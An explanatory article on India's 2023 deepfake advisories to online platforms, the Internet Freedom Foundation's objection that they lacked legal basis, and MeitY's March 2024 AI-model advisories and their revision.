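# The Internet Freedom Foundation's challenge to India's 2023 deepfake advisories

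## What did India's IT ministry tell platforms about deepfakes in late 2023?

In November and December 2023, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent online platforms two advisories about deepfakes, which are video, images or audio made or altered with AI to pass for real recordings of a person. In both, the ministry warned that a platform could lose its legal protection from liability for what its users post if it failed in its duties over such material. The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) objected in a letter to the ministry in January 2024, and the foundation's founder, Apar Gupta, argued in print that such advisories have no basis in law.

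MeitY administers the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), and writes rules under it. In late 2023 Ashwini Vaishnaw was the minister in charge, and the junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, spoke for the ministry on deepfakes in press releases and in Parliament.

IFF is a digital rights organisation in New Delhi whose work includes responding to government proposals on online speech and privacy. In 2025, for instance, it called draft MeitY rules "well-intentioned but dangerously expansive", according to CADE's *IFF issues initial statement on India's draft information technology amendment rules, 2025*. In its January 2024 letter, IFF warned of arbitrary censorship, among other things, according to Digital Watch's *Internet Freedom Foundation raises concerns over Indian IT Ministry's deepfake advisory*.

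### The law behind the warning

An advisory is a written communication from a ministry to platforms, and the IT Act does not define the term. The threat in these two advisories rested on section 79 of the Act, the "safe harbour" for intermediaries. The Act, as quoted by Amnesty International (2026), defines an intermediary as anyone who "on behalf of another person receives, stores or transmits" an electronic record, or provides a service with respect to it. This includes social media companies, as well as telecom operators, search engines, payment sites and cyber cafés.

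Under section 79, as reproduced in the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's legislation database (UNODC, 2000), an intermediary is not liable for third-party information that it hosts or makes available if it meets certain conditions. It must either do no more than provide access to a communication system, or refrain from starting the transmission, choosing who receives it, or selecting or altering its contents. It must also observe due diligence and "such other guidelines as the Central Government may prescribe". It loses the protection if it helped in the unlawful act. It also loses it if it learns, or the government notifies it, that someone is using material on its systems to break the law, and it does not promptly take the material down.

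Section 87 empowers the central government to make rules by notification in the Official Gazette, and its clause (zg) lists the section 79 guidelines among the subjects those rules may cover (Indian Kanoon, *Section 87 in The Information Technology Act, 2000*, 2000). The government must then lay each rule before both Houses of Parliament for a total of thirty days while they are in session. If both Houses agree to change or scrap the rule, their decision applies from then on, but anything officials have already done under the rule stays valid.

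MeitY used this power to make the IT Rules in February 2021, and amended them in October 2022 and April 2023. The amended text, *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021), set out the due diligence that platforms owed when MeitY issued the two advisories.

Most of the argument about deepfakes concerns Rule 3(1)(b), which lists eleven kinds of content, including obscenity, copyright infringement, software viruses and unverified online games. Clause (v), on misinformation, covers content that misleads the recipient about where a message came from, and content that "knowingly and intentionally communicates any misinformation" or patently false information. In April 2023 MeitY added to that clause claims about the central government's business that a government fact-check unit has identified as false. Clause (vi) covers content that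 impersonates another person. The definitions at the start of the Rules include neither "deepfake" nor "misinformation".

Platforms' duty regarding these eleven kinds of content had recently become stricter. Until October 2022, a platform only had to tell users in its terms and user agreement not to post them. MeitY then replaced that with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to cause users not to post them. The change was meant to make the obligation "not a mere formality", in the government's words in Vikaspedia's *Government notifies Amendments to the Information Technology Rules 2021*. The April 2023 amendment also required the platform to make reasonable efforts "by itself". The rule still requires only reasonable efforts, though ministers tended to describe it as simply banning the content.

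Removal works differently, and here the Rules give three deadlines that are easy to mix up:

- Rule 3(1)(d) gives a platform 36 hours to take down unlawful content after a court order or a notification from an authorised government agency.
- Rule 3(2)(a) gives it 72 hours to resolve a user's complaint asking for the removal of most kinds of Rule 3(1)(b) content, misinformation included.
- Rule 3(2)(b) gives it 24 hours when the complaint comes from the person shown, or from someone acting for that person, and concerns nudity, sexual acts or impersonation, "including artificially morphed images".

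The 24-hour rule was the closest thing India had to a deepfake provision in 2023, although it covers only people who complain about images of themselves. Under Rule 3(1)(d), a platform that voluntarily removes listed content does not lose safe harbour by doing so, even though section 79 otherwise makes that protection depend on leaving content alone.

Under Rule 7, an intermediary that fails to observe the Rules loses the protection of section 79(1) and becomes liable to punishment under any applicable law, including the IT Act and the Indian Penal Code (IPC), then the main criminal code. A prosecutor would still have to show that the platform had broken one of those laws. But having to answer for users' posts as if they were its own is a serious risk for a large platform, because it carries so many of them.

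### The Mandanna video and the November advisory

In early November 2023, a fake video of the film actor Rashmika Mandanna went viral. Someone had put her face on a clip that Zara Patel, a British-Indian woman, had shared on Instagram. Mandanna wrote on X that it "really hurt" and that everyone was vulnerable to this kind of misuse. The next day, Tuesday 7 November, MeitY sent its advisory to platforms including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, as Outlook Business reported.

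The ministry cited section 66D of the IT Act, which is aimed at people who cheat by personation using a computer and carries up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 rupees. The government also told "significant" social media intermediaries (those with more than five million registered users in India) to make reasonable efforts to identify misinformation and deepfakes, to cause users not to host them, to act within the time limits in the IT Rules, and to remove such content within 36 hours of a report. Intermediaries that failed to comply could lose safe harbour under Rule 7. Odisha News Times' *Union Government issues advisory to social media intermediaries to identify misinformation* (2023) reprints the government's press release containing these instructions.

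The 36-hour deadline in the release does not quite match the Rules. Chandrasekhar said platforms must remove misinformation within 36 hours of a report from "either a user or government authority", but under Rule 3(1)(d) that deadline applies only after a court order or an official notification. His deadline was half the 72 hours the Rules allow when a bystander reports a deepfake of somebody else, but longer than the 24 hours Rule 3(2)(b) allows when the person in the video reports it. Outlook Business reported the 24-hour limit, so people reading the news that week could have come away with either number.

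Chandrasekhar also called this the second advisory in six months. Outlook Business mentions a similar caution in February 2023, nine months earlier, so either MeitY had written to platforms again in between or the minister's figure was approximate.

A month later, MeitY gave Parliament a fuller account. MeitY's *Protection Against Deepfake Video Crimes* (2023), Chandrasekhar's 8 December answer to a question in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, summarised the "advisories" issued up to then, without separating November's from any earlier one. The ministry had drawn attention to section 66D, the 24-hour rule and Rule 7, and had advised platforms to bring their terms of use into line with the Rules and to teach users what they may not post. Its wording on detection was mild. Platforms "may also" put in place technology to identify content that breaks the rules, as part of their reasonable efforts.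 On removal, the summary mentioned court orders, government notifications and complaints by the impersonated person, but omitted the minister's broader reference to any user.

In the same answer, MeitY misdescribed the Rules it was then telling companies to follow exactly, though the error makes little practical difference. It cited Rule 3(1)(b)(vii) as the clause on impersonation and described the platform's duty as informing users, both of which come from text that MeitY had replaced in October 2022. By December 2023, impersonation was in clause (vi), clause (vii) dealt with threats to national security and public order, and the platform's duty was to make reasonable efforts.

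### From the Prime Minister's warning to the December advisory

On 17 November Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned publicly about the dangers of deepfakes. Vaishnaw announced that month that the government would write regulations specifically for deepfakes, but it had presented no draft by late December, according to JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms*. Chandrasekhar instead met with the companies twice about the existing Rules, in what the ministry called Digital India Dialogues. Business Standard dates such meetings to December. He told the companies that the IT Rules already dealt with deepfakes comprehensively and that platforms had to comply strictly.

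The ministry issued its second advisory on 26 December 2023. (Some commentators date it to 23 December, but MeitY gave the 26th in its answers to Parliament.) This time it wrote to all intermediaries, a category that, as the Act defines it, includes much more than social media.

The most complete official list of its contents is in MeitY's *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), an answer to the Rajya Sabha of 9 February 2024. The ministry itemised eight demands and a warning. Intermediaries were to:

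1. Ensure that users do not violate Rule 3(1)(b). The rule itself asks for reasonable efforts.
2. Tell users clearly what content is prohibited, when they first register and in regular reminders, "in particular, at every instance of login". Rule 3(1)(f) requires a platform to remind users of its terms at least once a year.
3. Make users aware of the penalties under the IPC, the IT Act and other laws that a violation of Rule 3(1)(b) may attract.
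4. Highlight in their terms of service that intermediaries must report legal violations to law enforcement under the applicable laws.
5. Identify and remove misinformation, and information that impersonates another person, including deepfakes.
6. Let users, victims or anyone acting for them report violations easily, including from inside the app.
7. Obey the orders of the Grievance Appellate Committees, the government-appointed panels that hear users' appeals against platforms' decisions, within the time each order sets, and publish a report. Rule 3A(7) already required compliance and a report.
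8. Take additional measures against advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps, which have no obvious connection with deepfakes.

The ninth item was a warning that intermediaries would lose their exemption under section 79(1) if they did not comply. The ministry had put this more strongly two days earlier in MeitY's *Action Against Deepfakes* (2024), an answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house. It said that failure to observe the due diligence and grievance procedures in the Rules would mean "automatically losing exemption". In the same answer, it described deepfakes as audio or visual misinformation created or modified with AI "to dishonestly or fraudulently deceive" the recipient. This description is narrower than everyday usage, since it leaves out parody and special effects, and it has no counterpart in the Rules.

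MeitY was inconsistent about the status of the December advisory. The press release, which CRN India's *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules* reprints in full, presents it as a call to comply with existing law. But in the same release Chandrasekhar said that government and industry had "agreed to more measures" at the two meetings, and that the "formal advisory" incorporated these "agreed to" procedures. In December the ministry had told Parliament that its earlier advisories were "advising" platforms; by February it was "directing" them, and monitoring their compliance with the Rules "and the direction given in the advisory". A company could reasonably wonder whether it had received a reminder, a record of agreed measures or an order, and much of the later dispute grows out of that uncertainty.

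### What the public could read

The IT Rules were published in the Gazette, but the advisories reached the public mainly through press releases. The November release summarised the advisory in five points. Outlook Business reported only that MeitY was "believed" to have cited the 24-hour rule, which suggests that its reporter had not seen the advisory itself. The parliamentary answer of 8 December later confirmed that the advisory cited the rule.

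The release quoted two passages of the December advisory word for word, one on telling users what is prohibited and one on penalties and reporting to the police. The first asks for reminders at every login "and while uploading/sharing information onto the platform". The list the ministry later gave Parliament leaves out the reminders during uploads, but the ministry introduced that list with "inter-alia", so it did not claim to be complete.

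JURIST reported at the time that the ministry declined to share the full December text. The release did not mention in-app reporting, the appellate committees or loan and betting advertisements. The law firm Khaitan & Co's *MeitY's Advisory to Curb Deepfakes in India* (2024), dated 8 January, described only demands that were in the release. Some lawyers had more information, since Mondaq's *Combating Misinformation and Deepfakes* mentions the loan and betting advertisements and links to "a copy of the notification". But the ministry gave its own itemised account only in its answers of February 2024, six weeks after it had sent the advisory and after IFF had written its letter.

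## Why did the Internet Freedom Foundation say the advisories had no legal basis, and does the argument hold?

The claim that MeitY's advisories had no legal basis comes from Apar Gupta, who made it under his own name in The Hindu on 15 March 2024. IFF's January letter was about other things, judging by Digital Watch's summary. Gupta was right that MeitY cannot create a binding duty by writing to a platform. But much of what the ministry sent out was already in the IT Rules, so his argument matters most for a few demands that went further.

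### What IFF objected to in January

According to Digital Watch, IFF wrote in its letter that platforms might censor content arbitrarily and that nobody knew what the coming deepfake regulations would contain. It also urged the government to consult the public extensively and opposed relying solely on automated tools to monitor content. Digital Watch's summary includes no argument that MeitY lacked the power to send the advisory.

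The government's plans for new regulations were indeed uncertain. According to JURIST, the government had said in December only that it would amend the IT Rules "if and when required". By the time of IFF's letter, Chandrasekhar was complaining that platforms had followed the advisory unevenly and promising amendments within a week.

IFF returned to the subject in its *Parliamentarian's Guide to Digital Rights* (2024), which blamed "informal statements by Ministers and unnamed officials" for the confusion and warned that policy based on "a few closed-door meetings with technology platforms" could backfire. But the guide described the December advisory as "urging" intermediaries to follow their existing due diligence obligations, which is close to how MeitY presented it. IFF's complaint at this stage was about haste and a closed process.

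The complaint about process has some merit even by the ministry's own standards. In MeitY's *Regulating AI and Deepfakes* (2024), a 2 February answer to the Rajya Sabha, Chandrasekhar said that the government had made the IT Rules "after extensive public consultations". For the advisories, he described only dialogues with leading social media platforms.

### Gupta's argument

Gupta began by noting that the IT Act does not define an advisory. He contrasted MeitY with the Securities and Exchange Board of India, the markets regulator, which has residual powers to act in ways its statute does not spell out. MeitY has no such powers, so to impose a new binding duty on platforms, it must make a rule and lay it before Parliament. Platforms comply with its advisories anyway because they fear losing safe harbour.

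Under section 79, intermediaries are to observe guidelines that the government "may prescribe", and in the IT Act prescribing means making rules. The government would therefore have difficulty defending an advisory as one of those guidelines. MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021) open by naming the clauses of section 87 that authorise them. When MeitY described the December advisory to Parliament on 2 February, it named no authorising provision. IAPP (2024), the privacy professionals' association, also notes that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law.

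The IT Rules provide for advisories in one place, Rule 13, which allows guidance and advisories to publishers. The law firm JSA (2024) pointed to this rule when writing about MeitY's later advisory on AI models, and found the ministry's power to issue that advisory unclear. Rule 13 belongs to the part of the Rules on online news and streaming services, which a different ministry, Information and Broadcasting, administers. If anything, the rule supports Gupta's argument, because the drafters provided for advisories to publishers and wrote nothing similar for intermediaries.

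His point about Parliament is weaker, because a proper rule might have received little parliamentary scrutiny either. Parliament sees a rule only after the government has made it. In the same guide for members of Parliament, IFF complained that the government had amended the IT Rules in April 2023 without having tabled the 2021 Rules in the Lok Sabha, and that it had notified the amendment on the last day of a session.

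A rule does have to be published in the Gazette, so anyone can read it, see which power the government relied on, and challenge it in court. Gupta's other complaint, that MeitY withheld the texts of its advisories, matters for this reason. MeitY wrote to the platforms, not to the people whose posts they might remove, and it is hard for those people to challenge a letter they haven't seen. The complaint was partly out of date by the time his article appeared, since MeitY had given Parliament its itemised list in February.

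### Where MeitY asked for more than the Rules

If MeitY was only restating the Rules, a platform that ignored the December advisory but followed the Rules exactly should have faced no legal consequences. This is true for most of the advisory's demands but doubtful for four.

The advisory went beyond the Rules most clearly by requiring platforms to remind users of their terms at every login. The Rules require only a yearly reminder, so a platform that reminded users once a year would have complied with the Rules but not with the advisory.

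The demand about advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps is less clear-cut. Rule 3(1)(b) already covers content that encourages gambling, and it ends with a catch-all for content that "violates any law", so an unlawful advertisement could fall under the existing rule. But MeitY asked for "additional measures" against these advertisements without explaining in its list what they were or what they were additional to, so a platform already making reasonable efforts would not know what else it had to do.

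Proactive detection is the most serious of the four because it affects what every user can post. MeitY told intermediaries to "identify and remove" misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes. Rule 4(4) does include a duty to look for content, but only for significant social media intermediaries. PRS Legislative Research's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* describes it as a best-effort duty covering "certain types of content", which are depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, and exact copies of material the platform has already removed on official orders. The rule also calls for human oversight of the automated tools. MeitY sent the December advisory to all intermediaries, and the advisory's itemised list does not include this safeguard.

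The ministry's answer was that the existing rule on misinformation "aims to ensure platforms identify and promptly remove" such content, according to its press release as quoted in The Week's *Comply with IT rules* (2023). This argument has some merit, since a platform has to make reasonable efforts "by itself", and for a company with good detection software those efforts might well include using it. But on 8 December the ministry had presented such technology to Parliament as optional. By 26 December it was instructing platforms to use it, without having amended the Rules in between.

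Finally, MeitY told platforms to "ensure" that users do not post prohibited content, although the rule requires only reasonable efforts. This was probably not just loose drafting, because in its answer of 2 February the ministry spoke of "100% compliance" and said it had cautioned platforms about prosecution "if any of the prohibited contents is found on their platform". No large platform can meet that standard, and section 79 exists so that a company does not become liable merely because a user's unlawful post is on its servers.

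### The reply that MeitY was only restating the law

The government's best defence is that any ministry may remind companies of laws that already apply to them, without needing a special power to do so. The advisory did not create the penalty either. The loss of safe harbour comes from Rule 7, which has been in the Gazette since 2021.

This works for much of the December list. Intermediaries already had to obey the Grievance Appellate Committees and take down impersonations when the victim complained. Those duties applied whether or not MeitY had the power to issue advisories, so a platform that breached them could not defend itself by citing Gupta.

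For the other demands, the wording of Rule 7 counts against the ministry. The rule applies where an intermediary "fails to observe these rules", as reproduced in itlaw.in's *IT Rules 2021*, and an advisory isn't one of them. So a platform that skips the login reminders does not lose safe harbour for that reason, and MeitY's warning that platforms would lose their protection if they didn't comply was wrong for such demands.

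MeitY's conduct also suggests that the advisories were more than reminders. By February it was telling Parliament that it had given platforms directions and was monitoring compliance. According to Digital Watch, Chandrasekhar had warned that the government would bring in new IT rules if platforms did not comply fully with the advisory. If the existing rules already contained everything in the advisory, the government could have enforced them instead of threatening new ones. JSA reported that when MeitY followed up with an advisory on AI models in March 2024, both ministers said that one was not binding.

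Still, platforms had reason to take even the extra demands seriously. If somebody sues or prosecutes, a court, not MeitY, decides whether the platform has lost safe harbour, and it must work out what "reasonable efforts" meant in that case. A judge could treat the advisory as evidence of what the government thought reasonable in December 2023, without treating it as law. A company's lawyers can't rule this out, and login reminders are easy to add. Gupta's point that platforms comply out of fear is therefore plausible, although Chandrasekhar's complaint about uneven compliance suggests that fear did not always secure compliance.

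### What counts as knowing about a post

The demand that platforms find deepfakes for themselves also conflicts with the Supreme Court's decision in Shreya Singhal v Union of India (2015). The court struck down section 66A of the IT Act, which had made it a crime to send offensive messages online. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2015* notes that the court also strengthened the protection of intermediaries.

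Under section 79, an intermediary must remove unlawful material once it has "actual knowledge" of it. The court narrowed that phrase to mean knowledge from a court order or a government notification, and held that the order or notification must fall within the grounds on which Article 19(2) of the Constitution allows limits on speech. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, companies such as Google and Facebook would have to decide for themselves which of millions of removal requests were legitimate. Rule 3(1)(d), which sets a 36-hour deadline, follows this reading.

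A duty to search for misinformation and remove it would require companies to make those same decisions even when nobody has complained. The industry body DSCI objected similarly to draft amendments in 2025, warning that pre-screening "may conflict" with the court's interpretation. The word "may" is about right, because the court was interpreting the clause on knowledge, and the government can argue that detection belongs under the separate requirement of due diligence. That argument would be stronger if the government had put a general duty of detection into the Rules.

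### An impersonated woman and a political joke

Suppose a woman finds a video with her face put on another person's body, much as happened to Rashmika Mandanna, and reports it to the platform. Under Rule 3(2)(b) the platform has 24 hours to act. If it does nothing, Rule 7 applies, and it may be liable under whatever criminal law covers the video. Neither advisory changes any of this, so in this case the government's reply succeeds completely. One could object that a user's complaint is not the court order or official notice that Shreya Singhal requires, but that would be an objection to Rule 3(2)(b) itself.

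Suppose a comedian posts an AI-made clip of a minister singing about potholes, and a supporter of the minister reports it as misinformation. The minister never sang the song, but the clip may not be misinformation under Rule 3(1)(b)(v). The clause covers someone who "knowingly and intentionally communicates" misinformation, and a comedian whose audience gets the joke isn't trying to make anyone believe the clip is real. MeitY's own description of deepfakes would also exclude the clip, because it requires an intention to deceive dishonestly or fraudulently. The platform has 72 hours to resolve the complaint, and it can do so by rejecting it. Falsehood is also not in itself a constitutional ground for restricting speech, as the Global Network Initiative (2023), a coalition that works on free expression and privacy in the technology industry, pointed out in criticising the IT Rules.

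But the platform's lawyers also have to consider the December advisory, with its instruction to identify and remove misinformation and its warning about safe harbour. Deleting the joke is the sensible commercial decision, because it keeps the platform's protection, while leaving the clip up carries a risk, even if a small one. Automated tools would make deletion more likely, since software that detects a synthetic face cannot reliably tell whether the clip is satire. IFF's worries about arbitrary censorship and automated monitoring are most convincing here.

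The comedian has another problem besides the advisory. If the minister complains personally, the 24-hour rule on impersonation applies, and it has no exception for satire.

### The Bombay ruling on government fact-checks

The Bombay High Court faced the question of who decides what is false when petitioners challenged the April 2023 amendment on government fact-checks. One of them, the political satirist Kunal Kamra, feared that the amendment would lead to arbitrary censorship of his work, The Wire reported.

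On 31 January 2024, Justice G.S. Patel voted to strike the amendment down and Justice Neela Gokhale voted to uphold it. A third judge, Justice A.S. Chandurkar, sided with Patel on 20 September, and the court issued its final judgment six days later. According to the Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024), Patel had found that the amendment violated the constitutional guarantees of equality (Article 14), free speech (Article 19(1)(a)) and freedom to practise a trade or profession (Article 19(1)(g)). The law firm Fox Mandal's *Centre's Fact Check Unit Unconstitutional* (2024) notes that the amendment also went beyond the IT Act. According to Bar and Bench's *Five reasons why Bombay High Court struck down IT Rules Amendment*, the central objection was that the government would be the final judge of "fake news" about itself.

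The fact-check provision was not in operation when MeitY sent its deepfake advisories. In an order of 21 March, the Supreme Court of India (2024) recounted that the government had repeatedly promised not to set up a fact-check unit while the Bombay case was pending, and that the provision could not operate without one. So no official fact-checker could have flagged the pothole song under it in late 2023.

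The ruling indirectly helps Gupta. The government had made the April 2023 amendment as a proper rule and published it in the Gazette, and the court still found that it exceeded the Act. An advisory that adds to platforms' duties without a rule behind it has a weaker legal basis. But the court was not asked to rule on advisories, and the petitions challenged only what the government had added in April 2023, not the older words on misinformation that MeitY relied on in both advisories.

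## How were the advisories extended and revised in 2024?

In 2024 MeitY extended its December 2023 advisory by sending platforms more letters, without amending the IT Rules. In the best-known letter, dated 1 March, it told companies to get the government's permission before offering unreliable AI models to Indian users. The ministry dropped that demand two weeks later but kept most of the others.

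### The rules promised within a week

On 15 January 2024 the cricketer Sachin Tendulkar drew attention to a deepfake video of himself. The next day Chandrasekhar told reporters that compliance with the December advisory had been "mixed" and that amended rules would follow within a week. He said the contents of the advisory would be "firmly embedded into the IT rules", according to The Hindu's *Mixed response to advisory on Deepfakes* (2024). He also threatened to block platforms that took a casual attitude to deepfakes.

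Chandrasekhar then explained why the government needed new rules. It had used the advisory to suggest changes to platforms' terms of use, but, he said, "That prescription is not there in the rules". If platforms did not follow the suggestion, the government would write it into the Rules and make it compulsory. This is hard to reconcile with MeitY's press release, in which it had presented the December advisory as a call to comply with existing law. The minister had conceded much of what Gupta would argue on this point two months later.

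It would have been proper for MeitY to ask first and legislate afterwards, and Gupta would have had less to complain about if it had. But in the same remarks Chandrasekhar said that platforms' duties were not a matter of "best effort", even though the Rules ask only for reasonable efforts. The new rules did not follow either. When a member of the Rajya Sabha asked on 9 February whether the government planned to make a new policy or amend the existing one, MeitY mentioned no planned amendment. In late November, in MeitY's *Initiatives to Counter Deepfake Technology* (2024), the new junior minister, Jitin Prasada, still listed only the amendments of October 2022 and April 2023. The ministry did not make rules specifically on deepfakes until 2026.

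### The advisory of 1 March

MeitY wrote to platforms again on 1 March, in *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). Sandip Chatterjee, who coordinated the ministry's cyber law group, sent the letter. He described it as a continuation of the December advisory, enclosed a copy, and said that companies were still failing in their due diligence. Companies had to meet the new demands as well as the old ones.

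The demand that drew the most attention was that companies get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to users on the "Indian Internet". Companies also had to label these models with a warning that the output might be wrong. Chatterjee suggested a consent pop-up as one way to warn users. He did not explain how to apply for permission, who would decide, what standard a model had to meet or how long a decision would take. He also did not define "unreliable", which could cover every chatbot on the market because all language models make mistakes.

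MeitY also wanted companies to label AI-made text, images, audio and video that someone might use as misinformation or a deepfake, or to embed permanent metadata (identifying information stored inside the file). The letter doesn't make clear whether the label only had to show that somebody had made the content with the company's software, or also had to identify the user and the "creator or first originator" of the deepfake.

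The second reading goes well beyond the Rules. Rule 4(2) already covers tracing the first originator of a message, but only for significant social media intermediaries. MeitY had told Parliament in February that the rule covers matters such as national security, public order, rape and child sexual abuse material. The law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan pointed out that the advisory extended the idea to intermediaries and platforms in general. The comedian with the pothole song would have risked being identified as well as having the clip deleted.

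The law firm AZB & Partners noted in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) that watermarks are easy to remove and that a platform that merely hosts a video has no control over the software that produced it.

Chatterjee also told companies to ensure their systems did not permit "any bias or discrimination" or threaten the integrity of the electoral process. Rule 3(1)(b) mentions neither bias nor elections, and MeitY did not explain either demand. A company could test whether its chatbot answered questions about different politicians in the same way, but it couldn't know how much difference the ministry would tolerate.

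The letter ended by asking for immediate compliance and a status report within 15 days, by 16 March. Chatterjee warned that breaches of the IT Act or the IT Rules could lead to prosecution, but he specified no penalty for launching a model without permission. Since the Rules did not require permission, it is hard to see what penalty could have applied.

### Gemini's answer about the Prime Minister

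Shortly before MeitY sent the letter, a journalist asked Gemini, Google's AI chatbot, whether Narendra Modi was a fascist. Sinha's *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (2024) recounts that Chandrasekhar called the chatbot's response a direct violation of the intermediary rules and criminal law. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) also treats the advisory as a response to the episode, and as part of a wider increase in scrutiny of foreign technology companies before the general election, which began on 19 April.

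The ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, gave a less pointed explanation. According to Mondaq's *AI In The Spotlight* (2024), he said that MeitY had acted mainly because AI tools produced different results depending on where people used them, which could become a significant concern before the election. His explanation is compatible with the Gemini story. The clause on bias and elections fits a complaint about what a chatbot wrote about a politician, but it would make little sense as a response to fake videos of film actors.

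The intermediary rules also fit this case poorly, because safe harbour and Rule 3(1)(b) both concern what users post, and Gemini had composed the answer itself. A court might well decide that Google was not acting as an intermediary when its chatbot answered a question. Google would then have no safe harbour to lose and would have to defend the answer under ordinary law. MeitY nevertheless tried to apply these rules to chatbots.

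### Two posts on 4 March

Chandrasekhar responded to the hostile reaction by posting two clarifications on X on 4 March. In the first, he wrote that the advisory applied only to "significant platforms" and not to startups. According to AZB & Partners, Vaishnaw said the same day that the advisory was aimed at significant social media intermediaries and was not binding.

These assurances didn't match Chatterjee's letter, which was addressed to "all intermediaries / platforms". Neither the Act nor the Rules define "platform" or "startup", and some startups have very many users. A founder who relied on the minister's social media post would have been giving it more weight than a signed letter from the ministry.

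In the second post, Chandrasekhar described permission as a kind of insurance. He argued that companies that released "lab level" AI to the public already risked prosecution and the loss of safe harbour if it enabled unlawful content, and that they could protect themselves by asking the government first. He blamed the "noise and confusion" on people who should have known better.

Sinha, a fellow at Tech Policy Press, objected that if the advisory only repeated existing liabilities, it was unclear what law allowed the government to offer protection from them. Sinha also argued that if permission did protect companies, the minister had no good reason to deny it to startups. The first objection seems decisive, because Section 79 sets out the conditions for safe harbour and a ministry's approval of an AI model is not one of them. A company with MeitY's permission could still have lost in court.

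### Permission without a licensing law

Startup founders objected mainly to the cost. Some warned that the requirement "kills startups trying to build something in the field" and favours corporations that can pay for testing and government approvals. Dhameliya (2024), in *Advisory by MeitY on Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, names Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, among the critics. Chandrasekhar partly answered them in his first post, at least for companies that were clearly small enough for it to cover.

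Exemptions could not answer the legal objection as easily. A requirement to get the state's permission before offering a product is a licensing requirement, and MeitY cited no provision that empowered it to impose one. Gupta's argument that a new binding duty needs a rule applies more clearly to this requirement than to anything in the December advisory, because most of that advisory's demands had a counterpart in the Rules. Sinha likewise wrote that advisories have no statutory force and can only clarify existing law.

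Vaishnaw's reply that the advisory wasn't binding answers the legal objection, but it also concedes that companies didn't need permission. In that case, Chatterjee should not have written that the use of such models "must" have it. Large companies still had an obvious reason to ask, since the ministry that wanted them to seek permission had just accused Google of breaking the law.

### What changed on 15 March

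On the evening of Friday 15 March, the day before the status reports were due, MeitY replaced the advisory. It did so "in suppression of" the earlier one, according to the wording quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt Removes Permit Requirement For Untested AI Models; Calls For Labelling Content*, presumably meaning "supersession". The main clauses compare as follows:

| Subject | 1 March advisory | 15 March advisory |
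|---|---|---|
| Under-tested or unreliable AI models | Government permission and a warning label | Warning label only |
| Unlawful content made or shared with AI | Content that breaches Rule 3(1)(b) or the IT Act | The same, plus content that breaches other laws |
| Bias and elections | No bias, discrimination or threat to the electoral process | Unchanged |
| Terms of use | Tell users the consequences of dealing with unlawful content | Essentially unchanged |
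| Possible deepfakes and misinformation | Label or permanent metadata, with mention of the first originator | Label or permanent metadata, which should also identify a user who alters the content |
| Status report to MeitY | Within 15 days | None |

Published accounts differ on whom the metadata should identify. Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* still includes the first originator among them. Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan's comparison says MeitY replaced that demand with one to identify users who make changes, and Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout* says the same. Under either reading, MeitY still wanted the file to identify a person as well as show that the content was synthetic.

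The second advisory's warning about penalties differed little from the one MeitY issued on 1 March. Both mentioned users and criminal laws other than the IT Act. The second changed "or" to "and" in the list of those who might face consequences, but the laws applied to all of them anyway. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* nevertheless describes the second advisory as harsher, because it exposed users as well as companies to prosecution under the IT Act and other criminal laws.

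A more consequential disagreement is over whether the permission requirement survived for the biggest companies. It did not, although a law-firm note of 27 March, carried by Mondaq, says it did for eight platforms. The revised clause, as Lexplosion sets it out, lets companies deploy unreliable models "only after appropriately labelling" the possible errors, and it neither mentions permission nor treats large platforms separately. AZB & Partners also report that MeitY removed the requirement outright.

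The exception described in the note probably comes from a misreading of the advisory's mailing list. MeitY sent the new advisory to eight recipients: Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp; Google with YouTube; Microsoft with LinkedIn; Snap; Twitter; and the Indian social network ShareChat. The same eight had received the December and 1 March advisories, according to Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024). Inc42 reported that the software company Adobe and the Indian AI developers Sarvam AI and Krutrim did not receive the new one.

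MeitY addressed these advisories to every intermediary in India but sent them to only a handful. This fits the ministers' claim that they had only large platforms in mind. But MeitY did not write that limit into the revised advisory, although both ministers had already announced it and MeitY had two weeks to add it. A smaller company reading the advisory in the press would have seen that it applied to "intermediaries" and "platforms" without exception.

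The December advisory remained in place. JSA noted that MeitY issued the March replacement as a continuation of it, and according to IPRMENTLAW, the March guidelines were "in addition to" those of December. Platforms were therefore still supposed to remind users of the rules at every login and to find and remove deepfakes themselves, and were now also supposed to meet the demands on AI.

Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, argued that the quick reversal showed agility and that MeitY was now trusting companies to balance innovation against risk, while acknowledging that the government had kept a "hammer" nearby. The reversal did spare developers a badly designed approval process. But MeitY could change course in two weeks because it had never made a rule, and it could have changed back just as quickly for the same reason.

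Gupta's objections also apply to the replacement. MeitY removed the demand that most obviously needed a legal basis, but it still asked for metadata and freedom from bias, though no rule required either. AZB & Partners concluded that the new advisory was not binding because MeitY had not issued it under any applicable provision of the Act. The firm still said the advisory's demands were "of interest for all intermediaries", and suggested that companies consider presenting their position to the government as voluntary compliance. Gupta had described roughly this behaviour, with platforms acting on an advisory even though their own lawyers think it isn't binding.

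### What IFF asked for instead

Although IFF challenged the advisories, it wanted platforms to act on deepfakes. In spring 2024 it wrote to the Election Commission of India with two other digital rights groups, SFLC.in (the Software Freedom Law Center, India) and Access Now. IFF and SFLC.in also wrote to Google, Meta and Snap. The letters followed a panel discussion on 7 March about digital interference in the election, and are reprinted in SFLC.in's *Joint Letters to ECI and Platform Companies on Generative AI* (2024).

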